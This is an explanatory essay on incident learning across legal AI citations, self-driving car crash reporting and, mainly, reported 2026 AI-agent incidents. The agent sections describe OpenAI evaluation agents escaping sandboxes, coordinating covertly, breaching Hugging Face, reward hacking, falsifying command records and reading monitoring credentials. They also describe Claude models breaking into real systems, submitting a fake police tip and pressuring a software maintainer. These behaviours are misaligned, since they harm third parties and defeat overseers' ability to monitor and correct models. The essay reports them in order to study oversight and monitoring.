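Newer models have not always produced fewer false citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. If a brief cites ten cases and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is about 12 percent with that version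 of GPT-4o and 49 percent with GPT-5.1.

Newer models may invent far fewer citations, though many people still use older ones. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a study, reported by Nature in November 2026, in which the latest models almost never cited academic sources that did not exist. The faults that disappeared in newer models did so an average of about 16 months after researchers first described them. Developers may have learned from those descriptions, or general progress may have removed the faults anyway.

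The count may also have fallen because the remaining errors are harder to find. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A judge can discover with one search that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to discover that a brief misrepresents it.

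### What data would settle the question

Courts could learn more from a regular audit than from waiting for somebody to catch a mistake. Every few months, researchers would take a random sample of filings, check every citation, and find out, as far as possible, who had used AI. They could then calculate the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations and see whether it was falling.

To tell whether people had learned, the researchers would also need to know which model each person used and whether that person had used AI for a filing before. If false citations became rarer among people using the same model, users had probably become more careful, but if they became rarer only when people switched to a newer model, the developers would deserve more of the credit. Comparing courts that introduced automatic screening at different times could show whether screening works.

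A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The team found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers. Because the team checked every paper in its sample, better detection by readers or editors cannot explain the increase.

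Even this audit cannot show whether scientists who use AI have become more careful, because it measures the rate among all papers, and more scientists now use AI. Results also depend heavily on the method and the choice of papers. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of papers, while *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimated almost 147,000 in 2025 alone, from a collection that also included papers not yet peer-reviewed. A court audit would therefore have to use the same method every time to show a trend. It would also need cooperation from state trial courts, which handle most American cases but whose records are often hard for outsiders to search.

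## Self-driving cars: one fix for a whole fleet

Self-driving car crashes should be far easier to learn from than invented legal citations, many of which courts miss. A crash is hard to overlook, the car's sensors record it, and US rules require the company to report it. Each lawyer has to learn about invented citations separately, but engineers can send every car a fix as a software update, so nobody has to remember a warning.

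This can happen quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, failed to stop for a flooded stretch of road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions the same day, and the interim update covered all 3,791 affected cars.

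### What companies have to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers self-driving systems and also driver assistance that both steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash meets one of these thresholds:

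| What happened | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
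| A close call without any impact | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if its only source is an unchecked news story. NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company can ask it to keep the written account of the crash confidential. A late, incomplete or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

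Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to report every self-driving crash, however minor. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that agency staff often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contacted the agency directly about serious crashes. NHTSA expects the changes to cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that under-report.

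The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA planned to turn it into a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In May 2026 the agency was still relying on the order and seeking approval to collect the reports for another three years.

### Cruise: the dragging that the first report left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

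Under the version of the order then in force, Cruise had a day to report the crash. Its report and next update both described the collision but left out the dragging. The dragging was the most important part for anyone trying to prevent a recurrence. Without it, the crash looked like the fault of a human driver, and the self-driving car seemed to have braked but been unable to stop in time.

Cruise employees also met officials on 3 October. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said in its suspension order that the video Cruise showed the department's staff ended when the car first stopped. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had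 tried to play the whole video at meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interrupted it at some of them. The firm also reported that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before those meetings.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay still after such a collision. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

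In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. The settlement also required Cruise to tell the agency how well its cars obeyed traffic laws, which the general order does not require of other companies. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

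The technical part of learning worked well, since Cruise had the recording, found the cause and had a remedy within about five weeks. The reporting failed. A law can require a report by a certain date, but unless the regulator can see the original recording, it relies on the people who write the report to include the important facts.

### Waymo: a fault that one software update spread

Every US state requires drivers to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. The general order does not require an operator to report a car that drives past without hitting anyone, because that is not a crash. NHTSA learned of the problem at Waymo from an Atlanta television station, which broadcast video in September 2025 of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The agency opened an investigation on 17 October, and its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a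 stopped school bus* (2025), lists "Media Reports" as the prompt.

The best records came from school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district put cameras on all 519 of them in 2024 to catch human drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. From the start of the school year to 20 November 2025, the cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, or about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, describes one car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

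Waymo was also monitoring its cars, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes what its engineers found. The cars had long had a feature that stopped them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off because its software classified it as blocking the bus. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September through the same system that lets engineers correct every car at once, so every car received the fault. The first known event followed on 22 September.

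Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. The fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November.

On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December. The cars already had the new software, so the filing changed nothing in them, but it put the company's diagnosis and remedy on public record, where NHTSA could check them against later events.

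### The violations after the fix

Austin complained in its letter that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. Later violations are harder to explain. Austin's count reached 24 by mid-January 2026. In December, *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations since May 2025, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine by late January. Federal investigators added another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

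The NTSB, which had investigated the Washington air collision, opened its own inquiry in January. Its preliminary findings on one case point to a cause that the fix did not address (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them right behind the Waymo car.

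Waymo had therefore probably identified one cause of the problem but not all of them. There had been hints of this in 2025. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations, although police do not necessarily issue a citation for each violation. If Atlanta's count did begin with a case in May, that case came three months before the faulty release. NHTSA had also considered human error. On 3 December, it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain what part remote assistants played when a car met a stopped school bus. The answer was due on 20 January, eight days after the assistant's mistake.

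Keeping the cars off the road while children were travelling would have worked whatever the cause of the violations. In November, Austin had asked Waymo to do this for about eight hours each school day until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. In early December the district lent it seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director. Waymo would have lost business during a pause and its passengers would have been inconvenienced, but children would have been protected while engineers looked for other causes.

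On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. It said most of the incidents it had found came after the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But the districts' published figures include about 25 violations up to 20 November 2025 and only about nine afterwards. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that the districts did not announce, or it left out many of the earlier ones. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the agency's filing marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny noted in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

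Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that record is complete, luck is unlikely to explain the lack of citations. Austin recorded five violations in the eight weeks to mid-January, including holidays. At that rate, it would have recorded about 12 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. If violations occur at random, the chance of none in that period is e^−12, less than 1 in 100,000. But the claim is Waymo's own and covers citations rather than violations, and the company did not say which change had made the difference. The NTSB may be able to identify it in its final report, which the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

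### Learning across a fleet and between companies

Human drivers learn individually to stop for school buses. Before Austin installed its cameras, the school district saw 10,000 to 12,000 illegal passes a year. It now sees a little over 7,000, and its transport director says there are fewer repeat offenders. Ticketing one Waymo car doesn't change how the others drive until an engineer changes the software, and then they all change together. Until then, the cars keep making the same mistakes. Of 83 parking citations that Waymo cars collected in Austin, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo's driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*.

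This makes an accurate diagnosis much more important than it would be with human drivers, where one person's misunderstanding of a rule doesn't affect the others. If engineers misunderstand a failure, every car gets the inadequate fix, and the company may believe it has solved the problem. Waymo could have tested its diagnosis by checking whether it fit each recorded violation, including those from before the August release.

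A recall also binds only the manufacturer that files it, and Cruise's code would not run in another company's cars anyway. Other companies could use the general lesson that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear that nobody is underneath. Cruise's filing was public, but no rule required them to test their own cars for the same fault. Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week by late 2025. If they had shared the fault, Cruise's estimate would imply a similar crash between once every five weeks and once a year.

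Tesla had trouble with school buses before Waymo did. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* reports that in 2023 a Tesla in North Carolina struck a 17-year-old who had just got off a bus, and that Tesla improved its software's response to bus lights and stop signs in 2025 and early 2026. Tesla may have been responding to Waymo's troubles, to its own, or to neither. Self-driving companies do not answer to any industry body comparable to INPO in nuclear power.

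### Crash rates and the effect of reporting

Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company says its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI that support the claim that the cars are safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes per mile in four cities, including Austin. The school bus problem doesn't contradict these findings, because none of the violations that Waymo linked to its software fault led to a collision.

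Nobody has measured how much of this record is due to incident reports. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) wrote that NHTSA had used reports under the general order to encourage several voluntary recalls, so the reports have led to some changes. But Waymo's crash rate is low compared with that of human drivers, and cars can be safer than people for reasons unrelated to reporting, such as never being drunk or tired. Waymo's engineers also learn from their own recordings, which contain far more information than any form sent to NHTSA.

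Even when the order clearly succeeds, it can be hard to tell what the company would have done without it. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation. The order secured a public record of a crash the agency already knew about.

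Researchers could estimate the effect of a recall by comparing how often the failure it addressed happened per mile before and after it. For school buses, they would need to know how many times Waymo cars met a stopped bus and how many times they passed it illegally. NHTSA asked Waymo for both numbers in December 2025, but the general order doesn't require companies to report either one, or how many miles they drive.

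## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face: warning signs before and changes after

Waymo's first fix for its school bus violations dealt with one cause and left at least one other in place. In early July 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, applied a fix with the same weakness. Within a week, AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated computers without direct internet access) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many left messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software, and some got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models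 and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI wrote in its 37-page technical report that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the breach the most severe incident the company had seen, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

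### Two months of warnings

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became an improvised message board. OpenAI then had several chances to prevent the breach or cut it short. Each failed at one of the six steps between an event and a prevented harm:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did | Step that failed |
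|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents exchanged notes, and one used a stranger's Hugging Face credentials | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 1. Noticing |
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board | 4. Reaching people who can use it |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | 5. Acting |
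| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Staff repaired the service and resumed testing | 3. Explaining |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet, built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because nobody noticed | 1. Noticing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were safe | 3. Explaining |
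| 19–21 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's network | Staff stopped the evaluation, linked it to Hugging Face and told the public | None, but the harm had occurred |

The late-May failure may belong under the second step instead, because OpenAI's published account does not make clear whether the team reported what it saw. Either way, people in the company learned of the message board twice, in May and on 27 June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July response had not known about the board or understood why the agents' communication mattered. Babcock & Wilcox had lost Dunn's warning about stuck valves in much the same way.

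The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. ExploitGym's tasks involve attacking software, so some suspicious activity is normal during a run, and the staff on call may have thought this activity was normal too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, in which OpenAI did pause a pre-release model after it left its sandbox and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

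Stopping the run on 27 June might not have been enough unless people also used the pause to find out what had gone wrong. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were briefly on hold after the July outage, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found signs of trouble that OpenAI had missed in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes his evidence that agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that they had succeeded. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching this in May could have prevented the July breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

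Employees had also warned about the tests themselves. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives because they worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. Like the tower controllers in Washington, the employees had identified a weakness but could not make the organisation fix it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, making a similar criticism that AI companies were moving too fast to do things well.

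The agents could have raised the alarm too. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. But according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the outside investigators found only three to six examples of agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none that actually alerted one.

### Why the July repair failed

After the outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal service. Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's maker. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed later that day, so a quick check would have suggested that the repair had worked. But about 47 hours after the service returned, agents reached the internet again, and they went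 on to exploit a different, previously unknown flaw.

Staff had treated the event as a security fault and closed the hole they found, but they had not explained why agents in separate tests were trying to reach the internet and helping one another do it. Rebuilding the service incidentally erased the message board but left the models unchanged. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents were using the first board.

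OpenAI later searched its training records and found that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. Probing for ways around restrictions became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

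Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. The first note in May also came from an agent that could not get the file its task required. If staff had checked which tasks agents were working on when they posted messages, they might have seen the connection to impossible tasks before the breach.

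The first public explanation of the attack was also partly wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Because the agents could already produce the answers, hiding them more securely would have done little to stop the attack.

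Researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The July repair supports this view, because it closed one route but left the agents with the same reasons to look for another.

### How Hugging Face's disclosure helped

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. By then it had closed the flaws they used, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

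OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July, but staff did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies compared their evidence and realized they were investigating the same incident.

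The disclosure probably made this easier, because OpenAI already knew about the break-in and had been in touch with Hugging Face. But finding the stolen credentials would have given OpenAI a reason to contact the company even without the disclosure.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' records with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used a freely available model on its own computers instead, and advised other companies to have one ready before they suffer an attack.

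### What the two inquiries covered

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day Wijk and colleagues published theirs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

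They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the evaluation itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators wrote that, apart from cases they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

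The independent investigators examined the agents but not OpenAI itself. They did not look into why the late-May observation failed to reach the right people or why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June. By contrast, after the vincristine death in Nottingham, Toft examined the whole system around the injection. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its response to the early signs.

The agents' attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July also fell outside the agreed period. They gained administrator control of a research cluster there. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* notes that no outsider has published an assessment of how this happened.

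The evidence was hard to study. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, then a much fuller set on the third visit, which led the investigators to revise and expand their report. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

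About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained false records, in which agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases that investigators found were small tests, easy to spot, and were meant to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But if future agents falsify their records more skilfully, incidents will be much harder to explain correctly. Air accident investigators rarely face this problem, because aircraft do not usually alter their own flight recorders.

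Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that a critical report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They wrote that this concern had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions.

### What critics said was missing

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that Hugging Face's own analysis of the attack contained more technical evidence. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and giving none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI's shorter summary does quote the agents. The omission of the employees' reasoning is more serious, because other companies would need it to understand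 how a sensible person could see the alert on 27 June and carry on.

Security specialists criticised the response and the report in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Jake Williams said OpenAI had known its agents were exploiting the internal service but had not added monitoring to catch them if they did it again, which Williams called negligence. Jessica Hebenstreit complained that OpenAI urged other organisations to learn from the incident without telling them what to do.

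Others wanted outside investigators to have more power. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB has in accident investigations. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's own investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the breach.

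### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped the ExploitGym runs, restricted network access from its research systems and removed the internal service that the agents had exploited. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release, and delayed a new model, Astra. On 26 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

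It then announced longer-term corrective actions:

- Automated monitors must read the reasoning that models write as they work, known as their chain of thought, whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.
- Clearer rules will set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.
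- When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
- New training will reward models for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping safely or asking for help. It will also teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.
- High-risk tests will run behind two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure does not give an agent access to the internet.

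The 30-minute rule directly addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to continue.

Even thirty minutes can give these agents enough time to steal credentials. At 04:35 on 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face, and by 05:04 they had posted the company's credentials on their message board. An alert at the time of the upload could have come too late to prevent that theft, but it could have limited what followed. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop an evaluation automatically if staff do not respond.

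Network controls, like the special connectors for spinal needles, do not depend on people remembering past incidents. But the agents had already found previously unknown flaws in one set of controls, so OpenAI also needs the monitoring and the changes to training.

Some of OpenAI's existing safeguards might also have helped. In an evaluation the company created after the breach, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. But OpenAI leaves out some safeguards when it tests what a model could do without them, so adding them all back could defeat the purpose.

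### Would the new monitoring have prevented the breach?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, then judged them on the same incident. That made a good result likely, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI cautioned that "future incidents may not resemble this one".

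Future agents may be less open about their plans. Wijk and colleagues found that agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that reads reasoning would be much less useful against a model that disguised it. Agents might also attack the monitoring itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents read secrets on OpenAI's network, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

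False alarms can also weaken monitoring. Tens of thousands of agents took part in the ExploitGym experiments that led to the breach. Suppose a monitor watches 20,000 agents and wrongly raises a severe alert for one in every 200. Staff would receive 100 false alarms, and if each took 30 minutes to check, checking them would take 50 hours for a single evaluation. Staff might start to dismiss alerts too quickly, or the company might make the monitor less sensitive.

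An early alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI's existing tools raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff correctly traced it to the agents. A monitor that gave one more day's warning would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, so the 30-minute rule may prove as important as the monitoring.

A better test would mix incidents that weren't used to improve the monitors with ordinary runs in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI could then measure how many incidents the monitors missed, how many false alarms they raised and how early the alerts came. It already plans regular simulated attacks on its research systems, which could provide some of the incidents for this test.

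## What laboratories and outsiders found when they looked for similar incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest was from April, and Anthropic had not noticed it until this search.

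A specific, serious event at a competitor led to this search within days, although more general evidence had not. According to The Decoder, a METR study to which Anthropic contributed models had by May already documented 44 cases in which AI agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### Anthropic's widening search

All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In the most serious case, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.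 In another, it published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside computers ran it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that led to these break-ins, or about one in 23,500. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that until then it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A sample will usually miss anything so rare. A random 1 percent sample of the runs would have about a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10 percent sample would still miss all six more than half the time. Anthropic also could not rely on the victims to report the break-ins, since the two organisations it had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected them.

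On 2 September, Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic had not said whether these three incidents were the only ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's outside inquiry, which had not yet begun, Anthropic had found a set that its first search had missed. These transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic announced on 9 September.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents again and no others that were as severe or worse. Finding all four is reassuring, but with so few to find, a search that detects only 47 percent of such incidents would still find them all about 5 percent of the time.

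Next, Anthropic looked for less serious cases, including some from tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a basic software flaw and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases, which included the State Department visa forms, had "minimal real-world impact".

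Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Posing as a witness, it submitted a tip about seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The department's spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

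### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident of its own on 4 August. During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. It had deliberately given the model internet access and, as is usual in such tests, removed the safeguards against cyberattacks.

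In October, the institute published a longer analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their restraint may not carry over to real work.

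OpenAI's agents had meanwhile been writing on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A group led by the Nightingale Collective recovered the deleted pages and published its findings on 4 September. It counted about 17,000 posts on the wiki and roughly 1,000 on other sites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the agents exchanged answers to their tasks and ways around the limits on their internet access.

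A wiki moderator had noticed the posts in June and begun deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day, which suggests that OpenAI knew by then. It said nothing publicly for more than ten weeks. OpenAI explained that it had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be reported in papers and system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

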